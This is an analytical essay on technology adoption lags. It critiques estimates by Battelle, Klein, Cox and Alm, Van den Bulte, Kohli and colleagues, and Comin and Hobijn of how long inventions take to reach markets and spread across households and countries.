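The mean for the nine innovations is 18.2 years. The three completed from 1960 onwards averaged 19 years, slightly more than the other six, and Battelle saw no sign that the period was getting shorter. But three cases are too few to show that it stayed constant, and their average falls to 12.5 years without the pacemaker.

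Klein also used lists that Alfred Brown had drawn from *The Sources of Invention*, a book of case histories by John Jewkes and two colleagues. One covers 20 major chemical products and processes. By Klein's dates, 11 of them took less than ten years, although he wrote that fewer than half did. The mean interval for all 20 is about 10 years and the median is 8, the same median as Enos's 35 cases. Most of the 27 electrical and mechanical innovations on a second list took more than ten years.

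Another of Klein's lists covered seven of Monsanto's own projects, from the artificial grass AstroTurf to a hydraulic fluid, which took between 6 and 22 years, with a mean of 12. Klein ended each interval in the year when a product's income first covered its expenses for that year, normally some time after the first sale. An interval of 12 years on his lists might therefore be only 8 or 10 by Lynn's definition. For some of the chemical products, he estimated the break-even year from the general course of events.

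In the pesticide industry, he found that regulation added to the delay, apart from the time spent finding money or solving technical problems. Pesticides that American regulators approved in 1974 and 1975 took an average of 97 months to get from discovery to approval. The last 42 of those months ran from the first application for an experimental registration to full approval. A feeding study alone could take two and a half to three years, and better laboratories could do little to shorten it because it had to run for two years.

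Klein concluded that the typical span of 10 to 25 years had not changed much and seemed unlikely to. His lists are much better evidence for a long span than for a constant one, because most of them don't compare periods. His position also gave him a reason to stress long lags. He warned that reducing the patent term would destroy an important incentive, and the case for a long patent is stronger the longer a company waits for its first profit. That doesn't make his dates wrong, and the Battelle figures came from other people, but counting up to the break-even year suits his argument.

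The work of the German economist Gerhard Mensch suggests another reason to distrust simple trends. In *Das technologische Patt* (1975) he argued that basic innovations, meaning those that found new industries, cluster in depressions, when established industries have stopped growing. If he was right, the lag depends a good deal on when in the cycle an invention is made. If a cluster came in 1935, an invention from 1900 would have waited 35 years and one from 1920 only 15. The lag would seem to be shrinking, but the trend would disappear with inventions made just after 1935, which would have to wait for the next cluster.

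### Why the samples disagree

Researchers disagree partly because of how they sort their cases. They can group innovations by the year the interval starts or the year it ends, and Klein's lists lead to opposite conclusions depending on the choice.

| List and grouping | Early group | Middle group | Late group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle, by year of conception | 23 years (1908–1934) | 20.5 years (1937) | 10 years (1950–1951) |
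| Battelle, by year of realisation | 19 years (1933–1947) | 17 years (1955–1959) | 19 years (1960–1966) |
| Chemical list, by year of invention | 16 years (1902–1913) | 9 years (1920–1930) | 7 years (1933–1942) |
| Chemical list, by year of commercial success | 7 years (1909–1925) | 9 years (1930–1939) | 12 years (1941–1953) |

Both lists show the lag falling by more than half when the inventions are sorted by starting year, but when they are sorted by finishing year, one list shows no trend and the other shows a rise. Silicones, which took 39 years, account for much of the rise in the mean, but the median also rises, from 6 years to 9 and then 11.

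Neither kind of trend is reliable. Sorting by starting year leaves out recent inventions with long lags, a problem called right truncation. An invention of 1950 that took as long as the pacemaker would not have reached the market until 1982, after Battelle had published. Sorting by finishing year can leave out long lags among the early successes. The earliest invention on the chemical list dates from 1902, so nothing on it that succeeded in 1909 could have taken more than 7 years, while a success of 1943 could have taken 41.

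Lynn seems to have grouped his innovations by when commercial development began, which comes late in the interval. An innovation in his post-war group could therefore have had a basic discovery decades earlier, and the computer and the machine tool both had long incubations. This means that right truncation, which affects Battelle's starting years, explains little of the fall in Lynn's lag. His choice of cases and the dates of the basic discoveries are more likely sources of error.

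Choices of date can also make single innovations look quicker or slower. Chester Carlson began work on xerography, the process behind the photocopier, in 1934. Bright counted some 20 years to the first year it covered its costs, in the mid-1950s, when customers were using it to make printing plates. The office copier, which had been Carlson's goal, took another 5 years. Battelle's entry for electrophotography, the general name for the process, gives 22 years, and the table in *How Is Science Done?* gives 15 for "Xerox copying". For cellophane, Klein and the textbook table both give 12 years, but Klein dates the interval from 1912 to 1924 and the table dates it from 1900 to 1912.

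The kinds of innovation also differ. Battelle's nine include three crops and two medical innovations, and the chemical list has none of the crops. New grain varieties have to grow for several seasons before breeders can evaluate them. The pacemaker needed electronics and materials that did not exist in 1928. It also faced social taboos and opposition from doctors, and the war drew medical resources away from it. The videotape recorder's designers could work entirely with existing technology and finished in 6 years.

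## Household products and the popular chart of faster adoption, 1980 to 2000

Frank Lynn had found that consumer goods reached the market and spread faster than industrial ones. Consumer goods are also easier to track, because American figures on what households own go back to the 1920s. Many people know these figures from a chart with one rising line for each product: the telephone, the car, radio, television, the computer, the mobile phone. The newer lines look steeper, so people usually conclude that each technology spreads faster than the last.

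### Where the chart came from

Cox and Alm (1997) published an early version of the chart, titled "The Newer, the Faster", in *The Economy at Light Speed*, an essay for the annual report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It showed how many years after its invention each product took to reach a quarter of the population. Electricity took 46 years, the telephone 35 and the car 55, but the personal computer took only 16, the mobile phone 13 and the Internet 7. Cox and Alm attributed the change to faster communications and more sophisticated consumers. The chart supported their wider argument that Americans' lives were improving faster than the official growth figures suggested.

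In 1997, *Forbes* ran an article on the same theme as the chart, Peter Brimelow's "The Silent Boom". The blog synthesis later drew on it, but warned that the data were too thin to settle whether lags were changing. Cox and Alm (2008) published a new version of the chart in the *New York Times*, in *You Are What You Spend*, and the *Harvard Business Review* redrew that version in 2013. According to Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024), which traces this history, none of the versions gives sources precise enough for anyone to reconstruct the lines. *Penetration Rates of Consumer Technologies*, a similar chart from about 1999, does list its sources, but some of its early household and electricity figures are staff estimates.

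Most of the lines in the Dallas chart show the share of households that own a product, but the lines for cars, mobile phones and air travel use other measures. For cars, Cox and Alm divided the number of motor vehicles by the number of people aged 16 or over, so a couple with one car counts as 50% ownership. For mobile phones, they divided the number of phones by the number of registered passenger cars. For air travel, they used miles flown per person as a percentage of the 1996 level. Air travel reached a quarter of that level in 1967, which was 64 years after the Wright brothers' flight. If they had instead used a later base year, when people flew twice as much, the chart would have given a later date.

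The Internet figure was partly a forecast, because seven years from 1991 ends in 1998 and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the report in March 1997. The computer's 16-year lag is also doubtful, because it implies that a quarter of households had a computer in 1991. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) found computers in 15% of households in 1990 and 35% in 1997. The Census Bureau has similar figures, 7.9% in 1984 and 36.6% in 1997. A logistic curve through the two Bureau of Labor Statistics points reaches 25% in about 1994, which makes the lag 19 years.

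### Changing the start and the threshold

The choice of start dates is a bigger problem than any of these. Cox and Alm date radio from 1906, television from 1926 and the video recorder (VCR) from 1952, long before shops sold any of them in quantity. But they date the personal computer from 1975 and the mobile phone from 1983, when people could already buy them.

*Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) provides dates that allow a fairer comparison. For 32 household products, it lists an invention year (when the last patent before launch was filed) and a launch year (when substantial sales data begin). The table keeps Cox and Alm's year for 25% adoption and changes only the starting year.

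| Product | Year it reached a quarter | Years from Cox and Alm's start | Years from invention (Kohli and colleagues) | Years from launch (Kohli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1928 | 22 | 18 | 6 |
| Television | 1952 | 26 | 25 | 13 |
| Microwave oven | 1983 | 30 | 38 | 28 |
| VCR | 1986 | 34 | 28 | 11 |
| Personal computer | 1991 | 16 | 29 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1996 | 13 | 26 | 13 |

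In the third column, the lag drops by more than half between the VCR and the computer, but the drop disappears when the same rule is used for every product. Radio, the oldest of the six, spread fastest from either starting point. The mobile phone and television each took 13 years from launch, although television's 13 years include the Second World War. Moving the computer's date to 1994 would make its lag even longer.

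The older lines at the left of the chart are more reliable. The telephone took more than 30 years to reach a quarter of homes, whether the count starts with Alexander Graham Bell's demonstration in 1876 or with commercial use in 1877. Household products spread faster after the telephone and electricity, but most of that speedup had happened by the time of radio.

The choice of threshold can also change the ranking. Reaction Wheel compares how long three products took to move between fixed levels of household ownership, so its comparison doesn't depend on a start date.

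| Product | From 10% to 25% of households | From 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
| Personal computer | 9 years | 15 years |

The computer is the newest of the three and by far the slowest. Nicholas Felton, who designed the 2008 chart, got a similar result when the blogger Jason Kottke asked him to line up the products by the year they first became available. *Regarding the graph of technological adoption I* (Kottke, 2008) lists the five that reached 80% of households soonest: radio, then the microwave oven, the VCR, colour television and the mobile phone. Felton admitted that this version involved more guesswork. He dated the microwave from 1972 and the VCR from 1979. Counting from 1979, the VCR took 7 years to reach a quarter of homes, rather than 34.

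The 2013 article compared telephones, which took decades to reach half of American households, with mobile phones, which supposedly took five years or less. The five-year count seems to start in 1990, seven years after mobile phones went on sale. It is also hard to reconcile with Cox and Alm's count of only one mobile phone for every four cars in 1996. The comparison is also uneven because the first mobile phone owners could call everyone with a telephone, while the first telephone owners had hardly anyone to call.

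### Measuring many products at once

A few lines on a chart can't show whether products in general spread faster, so marketing researchers studied larger samples. In 1980 Richard Olshavsky reported that newer household products had spread faster than older ones. But in 1992 Barry Bayus fitted diffusion curves to a large set of home appliances, calculated several measures of speed from them, and found that none was related to the year of introduction.

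Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, thought the earlier methods were weak and tried again with data on 31 electrical household goods from 1923 to 1996. He defined speed as the time a product takes to get from one level of ownership to a higher one, and measured it by the steepness of a logistic curve. Underestimating the ceiling on ownership makes a product that is still spreading appear to spread faster than it does, so he estimated the ceilings and speeds of all 31 products in a single model.

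He found that adoption had become much faster. The growth duration, the time a product takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, was 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. The logistic curve's k doubled from about 0.32 to 0.64, an increase of roughly 2% a year.

Then he asked what accounted for it. Three things explained almost all the differences in speed:

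- Purchasing power rose over the period, and unemployment went up and down with the business cycle.
- The population changed.
- The mix of products changed. Expensive items spread at a different speed from cheap ones, for example, and products with several competing technical standards, such as VCRs and computers, appeared only late in the data.

Once he had allowed for these, no trend over time was left. Buyers did take up new products faster in 1980 than in 1946, but not simply because the products were newer. If the explanation is right, adoption should keep accelerating only as long as households keep getting richer or the products keep changing in the same direction.

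Incomes rose over much of those decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the faster adoption was due to income. With only 31 products, a model's estimate of the effect of income could include some of the effect of anything else that was rising. Booms and recessions help separate these effects because they change people's circumstances without changing the technology, and Van den Bulte's model separates the variation within each product's history from the differences between products.

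He found that products that needed heavy investment in something else, such as transmitters for television or masts for mobile phones, spread faster than the others, as did products with competing standards. He measured these effects only after a product had reached 5% of households, by which time the transmitters already existed. His measure therefore leaves out any delay these factors caused before that point.

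The blog Reaction Wheel instead explains the changing mix by saying that products come in waves. The first electrical products could not spread without wiring, power stations and agreement on the type of current, while later ones only needed a socket. On this account, adoption sped up until about 1970, slowed when computing started a new wave, and then sped up again. The blog reads this pattern off the chart by eye, which is weak evidence, but the launch dates in Kohli and colleagues partly support it. Late electrical gadgets such as the can opener, the trash compactor and the electric knife launched within two years of their invention, while the personal computer and the mobile phone each took 13 years. However, the pocket calculator and the video game, which also came at the start of the computing wave, took only 5 and 3 years.

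The electric knife also shows that fast adoption is not a reliable sign of importance. It reached a third of American households in about seven years. The electric blender took three times as long, but far more households own a blender today.

### The wait before real sales

Kohli and colleagues focused mainly on the years that the diffusion studies leave out. They called the wait between a finished product and substantial sales the "incubation time". It starts after most of the development is over, and it can include years in which a company is already selling small amounts of the product. The modern zipper, for instance, was patented in 1913 but did not sell widely until the 1930s. Lynn's incubation period is different because it ended when a company committed money to development.

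The wait averaged 8.3 years across their 32 products, with a median of about 7. It was longest for the dishwasher, at 23 years (1889 to 1912), and zero for the electric knife. The average was more than 9 years for major appliances and consumer electronics and about 6 for smaller household goods.

These estimates are deliberately low because they count from the last patent before launch. For example, Kohli and colleagues give the fluorescent lamp a wait of 4 years, from 1934 to 1938, whereas John Enos had counted 79 years from its earliest conception.

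The wait did not get shorter. Its correlation with the year of launch was 0.02, or practically zero. The average wait was 8.2 years for the nine listed products launched before 1930, 8.5 for the twelve launched from 1931 to 1957, and 8.1 for the eleven launched from 1963 to 1983.

### How a long wait predicts a late peak

To see whether the wait affects what happens afterwards, Kohli and colleagues used a model that Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, had tested on eleven household products. Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f the rate at which people are buying. Then

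f / (1 − F) = p + qF

The left side is the rate at which people who don't yet own the product buy it. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that rate that doesn't depend on other owners. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the rate increases as more people own the product. If p is zero, this is Mansfield's equation for imitation among firms, in which adoption spreads only if there is already at least one adopter.

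Sales to first-time buyers peak at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Across the 32 products, p averaged 0.0076 and q averaged 0.276. A product with those values peaks after about 13 years and takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of its buyers. Dividing p by ten moves the peak to 21 years but lengthens the time from 10% to 90% only to 16, so a low p mostly delays the start. A low q slows the whole spread.

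Products that waited longer before launch also tended to take longer to reach their peak afterward, with a correlation of 0.68. Without the dishwasher, which took 49 years from launch to peak, the correlation in the published list falls to 0.54. That is still substantial, and each extra year of waiting goes with about one more year between launch and peak. Errors in the launch dates are unlikely to have produced the link, because a launch date that is too late makes the wait look longer and the time to peak look shorter, which would tend to hide the link.

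The wait had a correlation of −0.41 with p but only 0.18 with q, which was too small to distinguish from chance. So products with a long wait before launch also tended to start slowly on the market, but there is little sign that they spread more slowly after that. The same obstacles probably caused both the long wait and the slow start. Dishwashers, for example, needed special soap and better racks, and families had to change how they did the washing up. But Kohli and colleagues found no rule that covered every case. Room air conditioners took 22 years to reach the market even though they needed hardly anything else to work.

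Including the wait improved forecasts of ownership. Predictions one to three years ahead, based on four to eight years of sales data, the type of product and the launch year, had an average error of 33.1%. Adding the wait reduced the error to 26.1%.

Their data help explain why studies of acceleration disagree. Newer products had a higher q (a correlation of 0.50 with launch year), but p had hardly changed. The middle of the curve, which Van den Bulte measured, was getting steeper, while the slow beginning stayed about as long as before. The time from launch to peak sales seemed to fall, with a correlation of −0.61, but right truncation affects that figure. The VCR, the CD player, the personal computer and the mobile phone had not yet peaked, so the list gives no time to peak for them. The VCR and the computer, the first two of these to launch, had gone 17 years without a peak by the end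 of the data.

All 32 products were successes, since sales figures for failures are hard to find. Even a product that eventually succeeds can have uneven early years. Ortt and Schoormans (2004), in *The pattern of development and diffusion of breakthrough communication technologies*, describe the fax, which had a commercial service between Lyon and Paris in 1863. Newspapers later used it for pictures, ships used it for weather charts, and in the 1930s enthusiasts tried to use it to broadcast newspapers to homes. It took off only around 1960, in Japan, because the telex machine could not handle the large number of Japanese characters. An S-curve fitted from 1960 would leave out the roughly 100 years that the fax had already been on the market.

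### Colour and high-definition television

In *Technological acceleration*, an extract from his book *Where Good Ideas Come From*, Johnson uses television to argue that there has been no general acceleration. Colour television took ten years to go from the fringes to the mainstream, he writes, and high-definition television (HDTV) took just as long four decades later. He generalises this into a "10/10 rule", under which a new platform takes a decade to build and another decade to reach a mass audience.

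The dates don't support the comparison very well. Kohli and colleagues put the launch of colour television in 1954 and its peak sales in 1968. Their estimates are extreme (p = 0.00011, q = 0.64). On that curve, colour sets took ten years to reach 10% of eventual buyers and seven more to reach 90%. The data stop in 1970, so the estimated number of eventual buyers may be too low and the seven years too short. Johnson's ten years fit colour television if the count starts around 1960, the year Felton used, but not if it starts with the first sales.

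The first HDTV sets went on sale in the United States in 1998. If they became mainstream ten years later, as Johnson's figure implies, they took several years less than colour sets had after their launch.

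## Adoption lags across countries, 2004 to 2018

The figures on household ownership, hybrid corn and factory motors come almost entirely from the United States. To find out how long other countries waited for new technologies, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn worked with several co-authors from 2004 to gather historical statistics into the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. It covers 104 technologies, from spinning machines to the Internet, in 161 countries over about two centuries. Comin and Hobijn used part of it to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country.

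### Amounts in use instead of adopters

Shares like those Griliches and Mansfield measured require records on individual farms, firms or households. Comin and Mestieri suggest in *Technology Diffusion* (2014) that this is why nobody had comparable figures for many technologies in many countries after fifty years of such research. National totals are easier to find, so most of CHAT consists of amounts, such as telegrams sent, tonnes of steel made by a particular process, kilowatt-hours generated and cars in use. Researchers can then adjust these amounts for the size of each country's population or economy.

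An amount also reflects how intensively people use a technology, which a share leaves out. For example, the number of card payments per person is the share of people who have a card multiplied by the number of payments per cardholder. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity gap between mills in different countries around 1910.

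The simplest way to compare amounts is to find when the United States last had the same level. Uruguay generated as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its "usage lag" was 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a usage lag of 13 years. A country can be behind on this measure because the technology arrived late, or because it arrived early but was little used. To separate these two causes, Comin and Hobijn needed to know how the amount in use normally grows after a technology arrives.

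The logistic curve often fits data on the spread of technologies badly. In 2008 Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito tried to fit one to 5,678 combinations of a technology and a country. In 1,291 of them, the data covered only the late stages of the spread, so there was no bend to fit. In another 466, use was falling because something better had replaced the technology. The curve fitted badly in 53% of the remaining 3,921, most commonly because the ceiling kept rising. The share of households that own a car can't exceed 100%, but the number of cars per person has no such limit. Griliches measured shares, so this doesn't contradict his results.

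### How the lag shows in the bend of the curve

On a logarithmic scale, a country's use of a technology typically rises steeply at first and then more and more gently. The curves for different countries look much alike, except that some start later and some run lower. Comin and Mestieri write this pattern, in its simplest form, as

log use = b1 + b2·t + b3·ln(t − invention year − D)

where t is the calendar year. The terms work as follows:

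- b1 sets the height of the curve. A country that uses twice as much of a technology as another in every year has a b1 that is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.
- b2·t is a steady trend. It covers gradual improvement in the technology and changes in its price.
- D is the adoption lag, so the expression in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived.
- b3·ln(…) makes the curve bend. It adds a lot of growth just after arrival and less every year after that.

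The bend comes from how Comin and Hobijn define a technology. They treat it as a series of improved versions, such as successive models of tractor, and assume that producers gain from having more versions to choose from. A country that has just begun to use tractors has few versions, so each new one makes a big difference. The number of versions doubles between five and ten years after tractors arrive, but takes another ten years to double again.

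Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, also allow for income, because rich countries buy more of most things. The equation they estimate is

log use = b1 + ln Y + b2·t + c·[0.3·ln(t − invention year − D) − 0.7·ln(Y/L)]

where Y is the country's total output and L its population, so b3 in the simple version equals 0.3c. Use rises in proportion to the size of the economy. The last term allows for wages, which are higher in richer countries and make it more expensive to produce things with the technology. Comin and Hobijn took the 0.3 and the 0.7 from earlier estimates of price mark-ups and of labour's share of income.

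An example with two countries, 50 years after an invention, shows how the bend gives the lag. In the first, D is 10, so people have been using the technology for 40 years, and the curved term is growing at b3/40 a year. In the second, D is 40, so they have been using it for 10 years, and the term is growing at b3/10. If b3 is 1, those rates are 2.5% and 10% a year. Ten years later they are 2% and 5%. Under this method, the much sharper slowdown in the second country indicates that the technology arrived there more recently.

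The estimate of when a technology arrived in a country does not depend on how much the country used it. Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan's date is later than Argentina's, even though Japan had more shipping, because Japan's curve was still rising more steeply. But the fit for Japan is poor, since the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet and the equation has no term for that.

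The bend is hard to detect long after a technology arrives. If b3 is 1, the curved term grows at 1.1% a year after 90 years and 1% a year after 100 years, so a ten-year difference in D changes growth by only a tenth of a percentage point. A war or a change in record-keeping can easily hide a difference that small.

### The American benchmark and the discarded estimates

Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to the United States alone, because they trusted its statistics most and thought its markets were the least distorted. They then imposed the American b2 and b3 on every other country and estimated only b1 and D for each. This assumes that, apart from the effect of income, a technology follows the same trend and bend everywhere, and that countries differ only in when it arrived and how much of it they use. They also assumed that each lag stays constant over time.

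The American benchmark works badly for technologies whose use later declined in the United States, such as passenger trains and the telegraph. The fitted curve describes the data less well than the country's own average in a third of the passenger-rail estimates and more than a quarter of the telegraph estimates.

To test their method, Comin and Hobijn simulated data for computers using lags they had chosen, and the method recovered those lags to within about two weeks. But they simulated the data from their own model, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works on real countries that don't follow that model.

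Comin and Hobijn had more than ten years of data for 1,278 technology-country pairs, and kept 836 of them, or 65%. They dropped an estimate as implausible if it put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Nearly a third of the pairs failed this test. Some had data too noisy to show a bend, and others had data only from long after the technology arrived. In some African countries, growth in use had sped up instead of slowing, after upheavals such as decolonisation or civil war. They also dropped about 50 estimates as imprecise, which they defined as having a standard error greater than the square root of the number of years between the invention and 2003. This allowed a standard error of nearly 15 years for steamships but only about 4.5 for the Internet.

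### Forty-five years on average

Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated a mean adoption lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The 2008 draft of the paper estimated a mean of 47 years and a median of 35. The table gives the draft's results for each technology. The last column combines the mean lag with the United States' deviation from it, which Comin and Hobijn list separately.

| Technology | Invention year used | Countries kept, of those tried | Mean lag (years) | Middle 80% of countries | American lag (years) |
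|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 54 of 64 | 118 | 56–179 | 25 |
| Rail, passengers | 1825 | 60 of 80 | 101 | 65–126 | 57 |
| Rail, freight | 1825 | 41 of 85 | 83 | 32–124 | 48 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 44 of 67 | 56 | 17–103 | 35 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 67 of 142 | 54 | 8–100 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 93 of 137 | 57 | 25–74 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 76 of 123 | 46 | 19–67 | 15 |
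| Trucks | 1885 | 58 of 109 | 40 | 16–65 | 20 |
| Aviation, passengers | 1903 | 50 of 97 | 34 | 21–53 | 26 |
| Aviation, freight | 1903 | 29 of 94 | 44 | 24–62 | 29 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 39 of 52 | 16 | 9–28 | 8 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 70 of 71 | 14 | 10–17 | 8 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 83 of 85 | 15 | 10–19 | 10 |
| MRI scanners | 1977 | 12 of 12 | 5 | 3–7 | 3 |
| Internet | 1983 | 60 of 60 | 8 | 5–11 | 5 |

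Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in the lags and differences between countries for 18%. Another 11% comes from the overlap between the two, because the sample doesn't include the same technologies for every country, and 17% is unexplained.

Some regions' lags changed relative to the average country's. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore usually had longer lags than average for technologies invented before 1950, by 25 years for the telephone and 18 for cars, but they were at or slightly ahead of the average for computers, mobile phones and the Internet. Latin America went from somewhat ahead of the average on most older technologies to a year or two behind it on the three newer ones. Sub-Saharan Africa was about 30 years behind average on the telegraph but only one or two years behind on mobile phones and the Internet.

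The 45 years is the average time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. People often quote it as the time an invention takes to reach widespread use, but it leaves out the years of spread after arrival. Technologies usually arrive much sooner in the country where they were invented. By these estimates, the telephone arrived in the United States 2 years after its invention and the car 15 years after. By Cox and Alm's count, both then took over thirty more years to reach a quarter of Americans.

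The average also depends on which technologies are included. Those invented before 1900 account for 59% of the pairs, while the five invented since 1950 have a mean lag of only about 13 years. Each pair counts equally regardless of population, so Singapore counts for as much as China.

"Arrival" is a loose description of D. Comin and Hobijn count electricity's lag from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened on Pearl Street in New York, yet their estimated lag for the United States is 20 years. The estimate for passenger railways is even further off, since a lag of 57 years from 1825 implies that they arrived in 1882, when Americans had been riding trains for half a century. The estimate for mobile phones is much closer, because a ten-year lag from the first call in 1973 gives 1983, the year phones went on sale. In the model, D reflects both the wait for the first version and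 the gap between the newest versions in use and the newest in existence, so if a country gets the first version early but takes up improvements slowly, D falls somewhere between the two. The lags are therefore better for comparing groups of countries and technologies than for dating any single arrival.

The starting points also vary. Comin and Hobijn date the car from Gottlieb Daimler's 1885 vehicle and aviation from the Wright brothers' 1903 flight, both inventions. But they date electricity and railways from the first commercial or regular service, which is closer to innovation. The lags for electricity and railways would be longer if measured from a first demonstration.

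### Shorter lags for newer technologies

The average adoption lag is 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. The rate of decline is almost the same before and after 1950, so if the trend is real, it began long before computers or post-war globalisation. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the decline can't continue forever. The Internet's lag was 8 years, and at this rate the lag would reach zero for technologies invented soon after 2000.

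Discarding implausible estimates may exaggerate the fall in adoption lags. Comin and Hobijn kept 264 of the 280 pairs for technologies invented since 1950, but only 572 of the 998 for older ones. The plausibility test also rules out only estimates that are too low. If the true lag is 30 years, an estimate 50 years too low is −20 and fails the test, but one 50 years too high is 80 and can pass. That would raise the averages for the older technologies.

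It can't account for the whole fall, however. The older technologies have a mean lag of about 63 years among the pairs that Comin and Hobijn kept. Even if every pair they discarded had a lag of zero, the mean would be about 36 years, compared with about 12 for the newer technologies on the same assumption.

Later estimates of the overall average are similar. A 2026 re-estimate published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, puts it at 41 years for 31 technologies. The new estimate builds on the same model, so the similarity is weaker support than it seems.

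### Lags and income

Comin and Hobijn also asked how much of the income gap between rich and poor countries comes from late adoption. In their model, the productivity of the best available technology grows by 1.4% a year. Countries add capital as productivity rises, so income per person grows by 1.4/0.7, or 2%, a year. If countries differed only in their adoption lags, a country with an average lag 30 years longer than the American one would have the income per person that the United States had 30 years earlier, or about 55% of the current American level.

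Comin and Hobijn calculated this predicted gap for 123 countries and compared it with the actual one. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted gap was about a quarter of the actual gap, and in the published version they conclude that lags account for at least 25% of income differences. They consider this a minimum because poor countries often lack usable data on older technologies, which tend to have the longest lags.

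The calculation can't show that faster adoption would make a poor country that much richer, because the model assumes that barriers to adoption determine the lag and that income has no effect on it. A poor country may also adopt late because it is poor. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2006), linked the lags mainly to a lack of education and trade openness, but it covered only 21 countries, from 1870 to 1998.

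### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

If the newest technologies reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, it is puzzling that incomes have diverged so much. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri examined this puzzle in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017; published in a journal in 2018). They expanded the sample to 25 technologies in 139 countries, adding tractors, fertiliser, synthetic fibres and organ transplants, among others. In most cases, they also took the common trend and bend from the United States, Britain and France together. The mean lag was 42 years, and averages for single technologies ranged from 6 years for the Internet to 130 for mechanical spindles.

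Comin and Mestieri estimated intensity of use as well as the lag. They derived intensity from b1, the height of the curve, after allowing for income and the date of arrival. They expressed it relative to the average of 17 rich countries they call Western, a group that includes Japan. They then fitted a trend to each measure by year of invention. The table gives the trend-line values for three of those years.

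| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries (years) | Lag in other countries (years) | Other countries' intensity of use (Western = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 | 14 | 24% |

The gap in arrival shrank from 42 years to about 3, but the gap in intensity more than doubled on a logarithmic scale. In an earlier version, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships is 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers is 11 years behind America's. The vertical distance between the curves, however, is 0.9 for ships, a factor of about 2.5, and 1.6 for computers, a factor of about 5.

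Countries' differences in how much people use a technology are larger than the percentages in the table. Comin and Mestieri define intensity as part of how productive a technology is in a country, and use responds strongly to productivity. By their central estimate, a country with 1% lower intensity produces about 4.6% less with the technology, other things being equal.

Demand for technology may rise faster than income. Poor people would then spend a smaller share of their income on cars or telephones, and the equation would show low intensity when the only cause was low income. The main equation assumes that a 1% rise in income raises demand by 1%. Comin and Mestieri tested this using American, British and French history and found that demand rises by about 1.6 to 2%. With these higher figures, relative intensity in non-Western countries still falls by 0.44% for each year later that a technology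 was invented, compared with 0.50% in the main estimate. The average trend therefore seems fairly robust, but the year of invention explains only 11% of the differences in intensity among non-Western countries.

They also tested the assumption that the curve bends in the same way everywhere. When they let the bend differ between countries, they could not distinguish it statistically from the common one in 94% of cases, partly because many of the series are noisy, which makes differences hard to detect. The new lags had a correlation of 0.91 with the old ones, and both trends remained, which is more reassuring.

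Comin and Mestieri put the trends into a model of growth from the Industrial Revolution onwards. In the simulation, the ratio of Western to other incomes grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the 3.9 in the historical data. When they kept intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, the ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. These results come from a simulation, so they can't prove that intensity caused incomes to diverge. The intensity estimates show that a technology can arrive in a country soon after its invention and remain little used there for decades.

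### Faster catching up since 1925

An earlier paper from the same project, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), may seem to contradict this. It found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

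The two results can both be true because the 2006 result follows the same technology as it ages, while the other compares different technologies. For the two countries with lags of 10 and 40 years, the part of the gap that comes from late arrival is b3·ln(40/10), or 1.39·b3, 50 years after the invention. After 100 years it shrinks to b3·ln(90/60), or 0.41·b3, but any difference in b1 stays the same. Countries can therefore converge in their use of each technology while the gap that eventually remains is wider for computers than for steamships.

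The threefold difference calls for caution because convergence slows as a technology ages. By the same arithmetic, the part of the gap that comes from late arrival closes at about 5.4% a year 50 years after the invention, but at only 1.4% a year after 100 years. Newer technologies are younger when researchers observe them, so they could show much faster convergence even if the lags had stayed the same.

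## How much of the shortening comes from dates and missing slow cases

Comin and Hobijn's figures stop in the early 2000s, before anyone sold 4G service or solar power boomed. Carsten Fink, Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo of the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) extended them in *How do new technologies diffuse*. They added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) to the 25 technologies from Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*. Using much the same equation, they estimated lags for 139 countries and got a mean of 41 years. As before, the lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people there use it.

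| Technology | Counted from | Countries kept, of those tried | Mean lag (years) | 99th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
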